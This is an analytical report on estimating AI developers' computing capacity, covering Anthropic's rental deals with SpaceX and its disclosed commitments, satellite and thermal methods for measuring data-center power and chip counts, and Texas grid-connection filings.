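In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX had to disclose the terms because it was about to sell shares to the public. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage that set the fee at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Either company could cancel with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*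 (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion over the three years.

Anthropic's $15 billion a year would rent about 380,000 H100e at $4.50 per H100e-hour, the approximate price in SpaceX's contract with Google. That is all of Colossus 1, which holds about 276,000 H100e, plus roughly 105,000 H100e in Colossus 2. The Google contract is a better guide to the price than OpenAI's implied $1.70 because SpaceX signed it in the same year as the Anthropic contract. At $3 the total would be about 570,000 H100e, and at $1.70 it would be about 1 million, far more than Colossus 1 holds. If the money paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be about $6.20.

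Mistaking the $45 billion for construction money would give 1.2 GW, nearly three times the deal's actual size. Based on the power figures for Hopper and Blackwell chips, 380,000 H100e at these two sites draw about 440 MW.

The notice period matters as much as the price. Under the May terms, Anthropic was committed at any time to only the next three months' fees, about $3.75 billion of the nearly $45 billion total. If it cancelled, SpaceX could rent the chips to someone else, so the world's supply of compute would change little, but forecasters would have to remove them all from their estimate of Anthropic's fleet.

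Anthropic has since rented more capacity. Its agreements with SpaceX between May and October are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, as UA.News reported from its prospectus. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* adds that payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, and that Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice once fixed periods end in January and March 2027. If it gave notice at the first opportunity, it would owe roughly $16 billion to $22 billion from December on, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion. If it stays, $37 billion a year would rent about 940,000 H100e at $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than three times the capacity of Colossus 1.

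These payments can be checked against SpaceX's accounts, which show that one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its $14.6 billion third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified the customer as Anthropic. The May agreement alone would have brought in $3.75 billion that quarter, so if Bloomberg is right, Anthropic was already paying for extra capacity by September.

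### Plans that keep changing

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments grew from about $500 billion to $900 billion in two months, partly because they measured different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares two of the totals and notes that Anthropic had blacked out its own total in the October filing. The company had disclosed a figure by the time it sold shares in November, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* includes it. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) gives a narrower count, of leases that had not yet started.

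| Amount | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $321.4 billion | Global Data Center Hub | Leases signed by June 30, 2026, but not yet started |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, via IBTimes UK | Expected spending over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use |
| $542–567 billion | UA.News | $417 billion of signed agreements, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
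| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch, via IBTimes UK | Commitments and possible spending on differing terms |
| $900.9 billion | NDTV Profit | Aggregate compute and infrastructure commitments |

The largest total, $900.9 billion, is the hardest to convert to gigawatts because the payments run until 2045. Spread evenly from 2027, it is $47 billion a year, which would rent about 4 to 5 GW at Dwarkesh Patel's figure of $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt per year. If 60% of the money fell in the four years to 2030, it would rent 10 to 14 GW over those years. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost $103 billion a year once delivered, which is about 8 to 10 GW at the same rents. This is the most useful of these conversions because it starts from a yearly cost, but it gives no delivery date.

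Some leases are also closer to purchases. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion, excluding interest, to five-year leases under a plan in which outside partners provide the buildings and power. If those payments cover the full price of the chips, as the TPU lease appears to do, they would buy about 4.8 GW of servers at $26 billion per gigawatt. If they are ordinary rent at $12.8 billion per gigawatt per year, they would cover only 2 GW.

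OpenAI's plans are harder to follow because it has put off its own listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times, and hasn't published a prospectus. The evidence comes from testimony and leaks, some in dollars and some in gigawatts. Greg Brockman's figure for 2026 is $50 billion, while an internal forecast cited by Epoch AI put capacity at "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, compared with 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

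Each figure implies a capacity for the end of 2026. If OpenAI grows steadily to 12 GW at the end of 2027, it will have 4.8 GW a year earlier. The spending rate of $83 billion a year implied by Brockman's figure would be enough to rent 6.5 GW at OpenAI's 2025 price per gigawatt, or 5 GW if rents have risen by 30%. Other forecasters expected 5 to 6 GW. These estimates agree fairly well, and the leak's loose wording matters little, since a 2027 target of 10 or 14 GW would change the end-2026 estimate only to 4.4 or 5.2 GW.

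A change of date causes a much larger error. If OpenAI reached 12 GW a year late, at the end of 2028, steady growth would give it 6.5 GW at the end of 2027, not 12. So it is safer to start from the last capacity a developer disclosed and use its plans to set the upper end of a range. Estimators should also record the date of each plan, because replacing an earlier statement about gigawatts with a later one about spending requires a new assumption about prices.

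### Whether money or supply sets the limit

A plan also depends on whether the developer can pay for it. Epoch AI's study of the Anthropic programme concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the programme, yet investors lent almost the whole cost. They even lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% interest without a guarantee from Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75%.

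The guarantees weaken this argument. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the $34.5 billion, and Google conditionally supports the building leases, so the loans mostly reflect investors' trust in those two companies. Broadcom and its financial partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 GW by 2028. At $26 billion per gigawatt, equipment for 20 GW would cost $520 billion. Guarantees on the same share would total about $450 billion, nearly seven years of Broadcom's AI chip revenue at its latest quarterly pace. Epoch AI expects lenders to become more comfortable as the first deals perform, but the plan seems to require them to accept guarantees on a much smaller share.

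The cloud companies are also running short of spare cash. Epoch AI used the quarterly filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to estimate that their capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their cash from operations about 23%. On those trends, their combined capital spending would exceed their cash from operations in about the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's already had by June, when Epoch AI published the analysis, and Amazon's was close. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. These are simple extrapolations, and starting the trend in a different quarter moves the date for the five companies together by a quarter either way.

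Crossing the line doesn't stop construction, because all five companies are profitable and can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder. Wall Street's forecast for 2026 AI capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Chip rents were also rising, and Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that customer demand exceeded its compute. Since buyers have money and prices are climbing, supply is the more likely limit in 2026.

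Funding may limit SpaceX's new capacity in 2027. The company expects to have about 3 GW at the end of 2026 and to add another 10 GW during 2027, which would cost $380 billion at Epoch AI's rate. It plans capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, and a full year at that pace would pay for about 4 GW. Hargreaves Lansdown expects SpaceX to need more cash within six months, and also doubts that the company can find land, power and chips for 10 GW in a year. An estimator should discount the 10 GW target for both the funding gap and the possible shortages.

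Anthropic's commitments are far larger than its share sale. In November Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share and offered 956 million shares of its own, worth about $79 billion before fees. That would cover three and a half years of compute at its spending rate in the second quarter of 2026, but only about nine months of spending on its five largest deals once suppliers have delivered them in full.

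### Training or inference

Neither a funding round nor a cloud contract shows how much of the new capacity will go to training. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that compute among them. The chips in Colossus 1 could serve customers during the day and run experiments at night.

Company accounts reveal the split between R&D and inference compute only afterwards, and it varies widely. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so R&D's share was 60%. For two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, R&D's share was 79% at MiniMax over the first three quarters of 2025 and 95% at Z.ai over the first half. At OpenAI it was about half. On this evidence, a 1 GW contract could add 500 to 950 MW to a developer's research capacity.

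How a company divided its compute spending in the past is a poor guide to how it divides it now. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, even though revenue grew fourteenfold in between.

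## Measuring a data center from satellite images

Contracts and loans show how much capacity a developer has arranged to buy or rent, but suppliers can deliver late and customers can cancel. Satellite images show what has been built. An estimator can use them to find a site, confirm that it is an AI data center, date its construction and count its cooling equipment. The estimator can then use the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the site can use, and from that, how many chips it has. Epoch AI has published the most detailed account of this procedure.

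### Finding the site

Researchers rarely start with satellite images, because there is too much land to search. The Federation of American Scientists considers the images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Epoch AI first looks for a rough location in company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts. It already had the Abilene site in an older list of GPU clusters. After The New York Times alerted it to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there from an Amazon campus it had studied in Indiana. It also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio.

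Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from other large flat-roofed buildings, such as warehouses and factories. The first is cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the walls. AI chips give off so much heat that this equipment rarely fits indoors. The second is a neat row of backup generators beside the building, which look like plain boxes, sometimes with exhaust stacks. The third is a substation, which in the United States usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables.

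The visible signs of a data center vary by country. Chinese substations are often inside a rectangular building, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that those in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates can be indoors too. It also warns that a big building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. Telling generators from cooling units requires images with a resolution of 50 cm per pixel or finer. The simplest test is to look for fans, since generators have no visible ones.

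### Dating the construction

Dating construction requires much less detail. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same places frequently, and the images are free to download. Each pixel is 10 metres wide, which is too coarse to show a fan but fine enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Epoch AI used a series of these images to estimate when crews at Abilene cleared the land, started each building and finished the roofs.

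Free satellite images can also show that a press release was too optimistic. Khazna, a data-center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this, showing disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished on April 3 and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The planned opening was also delayed, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase. An estimator who relied on the original date would have counted the 100 MW over a year too early.

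Counting cooling fans requires commercial images, preferably with pixels of 30 cm or less. They cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. That is cheap for one campus, but the cost adds up over repeated images of dozens of sites.

### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment has to be able to remove about as much power as its computers draw. Epoch AI uses this relationship to estimate IT power:

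IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Cooling units remove heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from IT equipment, so cooling capacity is somewhat higher than IT power and somewhat lower than facility power. The cooling overhead, which is the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power, is therefore between 1 and the peak PUE.

Epoch AI estimates each unit's cooling capacity with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses the type of equipment, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils of refrigerant, are long boxes with many small fans. Images of Abilene show rows of boxes with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI identified as air-cooled chillers. Cooling towers, which usually get rid of heat by evaporating water, have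 a few much larger fans and need a separate formula.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, gives a worked example. Seven cooling towers stand beside it, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the site lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. Engineers conventionally allow 3 gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling tower capacity, and one such ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

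144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The model's figure for the cooling towers' nominal capacity is within 1% of the permit's. At the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Google, the building's IT power would be between 175 MW and 210 MW, depending on the cooling overhead. The heat the towers can remove in practice depends on operating conditions and, according to manufacturers' specifications, can be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction.

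Counting cooling equipment is also a quick way to check company claims. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, and xAI advertised 550,000 Blackwell chips for the site. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that an image published by Epoch AI's researchers showed only about 350 MW of cooling. At 2,090 watts of IT power per chip, 550,000 chips would draw 1,150 MW, and the visible equipment could cool about 167,000 of them at most.

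### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips a site holds. Usually the estimator has to infer the number from the power:

Chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads are the server and IT multipliers given earlier. For an Nvidia B200 the three terms multiply to 2,090 watts.

Satellite images don't show which chips a building contains, so Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying about a quarter before the building opened. It assumes B200s for a Microsoft site that started up by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two TPU generations for a Google site that was running in early 2026.

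Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates 369 MW of IT power for the first building of Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant. At 2,090 watts per B200, that would support about 177,000 B200s, or 447,000 H100e at 2.53 each, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 446,000. If the building held Hopper chips, at about 690 H100e per megawatt, the same power would support only 255,000 H100e. Guessing the wrong chip generation can therefore cause a larger error than the cooling model usually does.

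Epoch AI puts more trust in the reverse calculation, from chips to power. At Colossus 1, the 200,000 Hopper chips need about 290 MW and the 30,000 Blackwell chips need 63 MW. The total of 353 MW is close to the 340 MW of IT power listed in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The Federation of American Scientists reports that estimates relying heavily on the site's cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW.

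### How accurate the cooling model is

Epoch AI has compared its cooling model with other evidence wherever it could. In the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had another reference, such as a power estimate from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of the reference value. After further analysis, Epoch AI estimated the error range given earlier, a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases. At that level of confidence, a site estimated at 300 MW has a true value between about 214 and 420 MW.

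The 77–118% range probably understates the model's errors. Epoch AI's largest errors used to be bigger, and it tuned the model partly on the same reference data it now uses to measure the errors. A fair test would need sites that weren't used in the tuning. The wider factor of 1.4 is safer to use in later calculations.

Neither figure accounts for misidentified equipment. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, it mistook the large fans for evaporative cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat per fan because they don't evaporate water. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* counts 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across. If they all serve the first building, each accounts for about 2 MW of its 369 MW, compared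 with 15 MW for each of the slightly smaller fans in Omaha.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) still estimated that each building in Wisconsin would use around a gigawatt, but warned that these estimates were more speculative than the others. The current figure of 369 MW would mean roughly 440 to 520 MW of facility power, about half the earlier estimate. The entry for the current figure lists company disclosures and regulatory filings among its sources, but not the cooling model.

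Epoch AI says that a standard Amazon data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Its cooling model doesn't cover this design. It expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but Amazon is too large an owner to leave out in the meantime. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most IT power of any known AI data center, at 1,037 MW, until Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 in November 2026.

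For buildings like these, estimators need other visible evidence. The Federation of American Scientists suggests looking at images taken before the roof goes on, since the foundations may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. It also shows how to estimate a substation's capacity by comparing it with a similar one. The Memphis utility had announced that one substation at Colossus 1 would supply 150 MW. A newer one nearby covered about the same area, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility's statement gave the same figure. This method works only if someone has published the capacity of a similar substation.

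### Huawei's data center in Horinger

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, published in November 2026, Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI applied the whole procedure to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, China, where they had fewer documents to rely on. Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, and its documents indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which the company designed mainly for training and running large models.

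The campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-storey buildings. High-resolution images showed many cooling towers and chillers on the roofs in the West and South zones. In the North zone, one roof had three towers and a few small chillers, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Nothing had changed there for at least six months, so this was probably not a temporary pause in installation. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and excluded it from their estimate, which would otherwise have been too high.

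That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West and two in the South. The cooling model's estimate of their total IT power was 286 MW.

The next step was to decide which of the four were running. Cottier and Bye first checked that each building looked finished, with cooling, generators and car parks in place and no construction under way. In one image, what looked like condensed water vapor hung above a cooling tower. In others, some tower fans had coloured "ghosts", faint copies of the blades in different colours. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan appears in a different position in each one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the dates:

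| Image | Evidence | IT power running | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 (West) finished, fans moving | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Vapor above Building 1; a crane over Building 4 and no vapor | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 (South) finished, fans moving, cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 (South) finished, fans moving | 170 MW | 81,000 |

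The fourth building showed no sign of operation. A local government notice implied that it was complete in September, and Epoch AI expects it to start up by December.

The compute estimate therefore starts from 170 MW, well below the 286 MW of cooling. Excluding the idle building removes about 60 MW, leaving about 225 MW. Reports put the share of racks in use in the Horinger New Area at about 76%, which lowers the figure to about 170 MW. This adjustment for empty racks is one of the weaker steps, because the 76% is an average for the whole area and Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier. If they were full, the running total would be about 107,000 H100e.

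To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips were deployed four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, so the 910Cs contribute about 80,000 H100e. The estimated total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

They tested the result against Huawei's total output. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so the campus would have had about 11% of the stock available by August, which is plausible for a flagship site. This helps to rule out an impossible number of chips, but it is a weak test of the mix, which came from the same sales data. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes two checks on the cooling model's power estimate of 286 MW, which are the capacities of the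 campus substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW).

At the time of the study, Colossus 2 had 1.11 million H100e and 946 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger had about 7% of the compute but 18% of the power, because its chips provide about 476 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,210 for Blackwell chips. An analyst who estimated Horinger's power from its cooling towers and assumed it used Nvidia's latest chips would have credited Huawei with about 206,000 H100e, about two and a half times the correct number.

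The main conclusion holds across the whole interval, since even 141,000 H100e would be only 13% of Colossus 2. The 7% figure is out of date, because by the end of November Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the comparison is a better guide to China's largest single sites than to its total compute, which could be spread over many smaller ones.

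### Heat and exhaust

Vapor and moving fans show that cooling equipment is on, but they appear only in some images. Vapor depends on the weather, and fans can be too small or move too little to leave ghost images. Thermal cameras measure how warm the equipment is, so they give more direct evidence that a building is running.

SynMax, an American company that sells surveys of energy and industrial sites, flies drones with thermal cameras over data centers. Its survey of Abilene, published in *Vulcan Weekly Research*, found warm cooling equipment throughout the first two buildings. Crusoe, the company building the site, gave their opening date as September 30, 2025, but a commercial database, Industrial Information Resources, gave July 31. One flight can confirm that a building is running that day, but not when it started. Warm chillers show that the equipment inside is giving off heat, but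 not which chips it contains or what they are computing, although SynMax called the heat "definitive evidence" of AI workloads on Nvidia's GB200s.

Thermal images can also test a reported start date. At a data center in Vineland, a 50 MW building due to start in October 2025 had cooling units across its roof, but SynMax's satellite monitoring had not yet classified it as completed. The drone survey in SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* found the units uniformly cold, which confirmed that the building was not running. In Red Oak, Texas, Industrial Information Resources listed a 52 MW building as under construction with a start date of February 28, 2026. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* reports that it was already running on January 21.

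The pattern of heat can also suggest how heavily a site is being used. In August 2026, SynMax flew a drone over Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, found that only parts of one hall's cooling array were warm, and inferred a partial or rising load. Such findings are more useful for estimating use than capacity. Large AI data centers run below full power much of the time, so a partly warm array doesn't mean that the site has fewer chips than its cooling suggests.

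Satellites can do some of the same work. SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that these images often show a site going live days or weeks before any public announcement. It also claims that SatVu can monitor sites in any weather, although cloud blocks thermal infrared. These accounts come from companies that sell the surveys and have little reason to publicise their misreadings. But a SynMax drone visit costs $1,000, so an independent researcher could afford to check a few readings.

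Satellites can also detect pollution from sites that burn gas to generate their own electricity. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the contiguous United States every hour, to study the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. Nitrogen oxides rose as the plant ramped up, and reached levels far higher than its permit implied. Each TEMPO pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km, which is too large to separate one building from the next. The method also works only if the site burns enough gas to stand out from other pollution nearby. For a very large site, it offers a record of power generation over time that occasional photographs can't provide.

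### What the database misses

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's running AI compute. It compares the sites' total with the total from its chip sales data, so errors in either total affect the percentage. In September the share was 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By November the database had about ten more sites, but the share had risen by only one percentage point, partly because the world's stock of chips was also growing.

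Much of the compute missing from Epoch AI's database is probably at sites that are hard to find or that Epoch AI chose to leave out. With some exceptions, the database covers only data centers that opened in 2024 or later. Many sites below 100 MW get no press coverage, and together they could hold a significant amount of compute. According to Epoch AI, the 96 sites in one recent version had 15.1 GW of IT power, an average of 157 MW each. Adding up a company's known sites will therefore usually understate its total compute. The gap matters less when looking for frontier training runs, because those need very large clusters, and sites of several hundred megawatts are hard to hide.

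Satellite images also don't show who uses a site. When Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, nothing about the building had to change. Anyone assigning chips by the name on the site would have counted 276,000 H100e for the wrong developer. Epoch AI lists three users at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, but images can't show how they divide the chips. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as only "likely" users of Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, because cloud companies often keep such arrangements secret.

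The purpose of the computing is just as hard to determine, because a cluster gives off heat whether it is training a model, running experiments or serving customers. Thermal images could show that Abilene's first buildings were running, but outsiders know that OpenAI trained Astra there only because the company said so.

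## Using permits, grid filings and power contracts

Permits, grid filings and power contracts describe a site earlier than satellite images, which show only what crews have already built. Sometimes these records appear before anyone has cleared the land. In the United States many of them are public because a county, state regulator or grid operator has to approve part of the project. None of them measures computing power, so an estimator has to know what each applicant was asking for.

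| Record | When it usually appears | What it establishes | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax abatement agreement | While a company is settling on a site | Location, promised investment and jobs | Taking the promises as a measure of size |
| Grid-connection request | Years before the site needs the power | The largest load a developer might want | Counting speculative and duplicate projects |
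| Load forecast | About once a year | Growth that utilities expect across a region | Treating reported requests as future demand |
| Power purchase agreement | At any stage | Money committed to a power plant's output | Assuming that the power reaches the site |
| Air permit for backup generators | Before crews install the generators | Number and size of the generators | Assuming that they cover the peak load |
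| Air permit for gas turbines or engines | Before the plant runs | The most power the site may generate | Ignoring spare units and later permits |

Developers often ask a county or city for a tax abatement, a cut in property tax in return for investment. The agreement can show that a project is real and where it will be built, but it doesn't always name the company. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) describes how officials in Hood County, Texas, had to consider a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without knowing who was behind it. Companies use code names because a famous buyer can drive up prices.

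Job promises in these deals are a poor guide to a data center's size. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that Oracle representatives have said Abilene will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. A promised investment is more useful, because dividing it by the construction costs per gigawatt given earlier gives a rough estimate of IT power.

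### Grid-connection queues

A large customer that wants to connect to the grid has to wait while engineers study whether the existing lines and power plants can serve it. The pending requests form the interconnection queue. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, keeps the Texas queue.

ERCOT's queue of large customers grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By August 2026 it had reached about 474 GW, as Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. Data centers make up about 90% of the queue. The total is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served.

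A breakdown by stage gives a better idea of what may be coming. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reproduces the one for April 2026, when the queue stood at 445.8 GW:

| Stage | GW | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet running | 3.2 | 0.7% |
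| Running | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Developers may eventually build more than 1.3% of what they request, because the requests extend to 2033 and most are recent. Unlike the other rows, the last row measures the power customers have used, not what they asked for. ERCOT (2026) calculates the 5.9 GW by adding up the highest consumption it has recorded at each running project.

The queue overstates demand partly because filing a request has been much easier than building a data center. McEntush writes that developers routinely submit projects at several sites, many of them without a customer. If one developer requests 500 MW at each of four sites and plans to build at one, the queue grows by 2 GW for a 500 MW data center. McEntush works for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs AI companies, but Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, made a similar point in June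 when he said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

Even a sound project takes time to reach the load it requested. Abilene had about 103 MW of IT power running in late September 2025, 206 MW that December and 824 MW in November 2026. An analyst who counted the full campus from opening day would have overstated its capacity eightfold at first, and the estimate would have stayed too high for 13 months.

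### New rules for Texas filings

Two changes make Texas filings more informative. Senate Bill 6, a state law from 2025, requires applicants to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas and prove that they control a site. On June 18, 2026, the Public Utility Commission approved Batch Zero, a process for customers of 75 MW or more. ERCOT, which used to study such projects one at a time, will now study the qualifying ones together and allocate each a number of megawatts for every year from 2028 to 2032.

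ERCOT's chief executive gave state legislators a preliminary count of eligible projects as of July 28 (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). They totaled about 205 GW, including 65 GW across 150 projects that counted as "base load", a category that ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) reserves mainly for projects whose earlier studies met set criteria. Another 114 GW must wait for the batch study to allocate capacity, and ERCOT had yet to classify the remaining 25 GW. ERCOT excluded 315 projects, totaling 274 GW, because they had no qualifying study.

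A project's place in this scheme is stronger evidence that it will be built than its presence in the queue, but it doesn't guarantee construction. The process is running late, and the final transmission plan is not due until autumn 2027. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the queue on August 3, 2026 and halted new grid connections for data centers, then paused their environmental permits in September. The state resumed permitting in mid-November.

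The audit could become a useful source. Its questions to developers cover power use, tax incentives and water, and ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects by November 5, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. ERCOT plans to report its findings on December 10.

Filings in other regions may change too. On the same day that Texas approved Batch Zero, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six other grid operators to justify or reform their terms for data centers and other large customers, according to Texas RE (2026), a regional reliability body. They include PJM, which serves the mid-Atlantic states and part of the Midwest, and MISO, which covers much of the central United States. Estimators should not add the queues of different operators, because the Texas law covers duplicate requests only within Texas. A developer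 who files for the same project in Texas and Ohio can still appear in both queues.

### Load forecasts

Utilities pass their customers' plans on to the grid operator, so exaggerated connection requests can inflate official forecasts. In the base case of ERCOT's preliminary forecast, peak demand rose from 98 GW in 2026 to about 111 GW in 2032. Adding the large and medium customers that transmission companies reported raised the 2032 figure to 368 GW, according to Reuters' *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (2026). ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said he expected less growth than the forecast showed.

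ERCOT considered scaling down reported customer demand by a "realization rate", the proportion of earlier computing projects that had started up as expected. It recommended counting projects that qualify for Batch Zero instead. Adding only the 65 GW of base load to the 111 GW base case would put the 2032 peak at around 176 GW, and including the 25 GW it had not yet classified would bring it to about 200 GW. Both totals are roughly half the headline forecast, though they are crude because some of the projects may already be in the base case.

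Another comparison suggests an even larger discount. For 2030, transmission companies reported a total load of 208 GW based on contracts and letters from company officers, and ERCOT adjusted it to 138 GW, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. Most of the 138 GW is ordinary demand, which would be about 107 GW in 2030 on a straight line between the base figures for 2026 and 2032. ERCOT would then have accepted about 31 GW of the 101 GW of extra load, less than a third. Ascend, a consulting firm, assumes that 55.4% of proposed loads succeed. Both shares are based on forecasters' judgments, and neither comes from tracking requests to completion.

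Signed contracts with a utility deserve more weight than requests, but they should also be discounted. The utility AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted new load through 2030 that complied with Senate Bill 6, whose criteria include proof of financial capability, money up front for construction and control of the site. Yet this one utility's contracted load is nearly half the record demand for the whole Texas grid, and the company notes that the timing depends on the availability of resources.

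Regional forecasts are better evidence of whether a data center can get its power on time than of its size, which they rarely establish. One exception is a list of new loads, many of them large data centers, that MISO published in 2024 and Epoch AI has used.

### Power purchase agreements

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output. Press releases usually give the contract's size in megawatts, but for much of the past decade that figure was not a reliable measure of a data center's size. McEntush describes how Amazon would connect a building through the local utility and separately sign long-term contracts that matched its consumption on paper. Many of these contracts were purely financial, and Amazon did not always have to show that the power could reach the building.

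Power contracts may also list a plant's generating capacity, which can differ greatly from the power a data center draws. If the Abilene campus ran at an average of 70% of its 1,176 MW of facility power, it would draw 823 MW. To match that consumption over a year with wind farms that averaged 35% of their rated capacity, a developer would need contracts for about 2,350 MW, twice the facility's peak. Nuclear or gas contracts come closer to the load because those plants can run around the clock.

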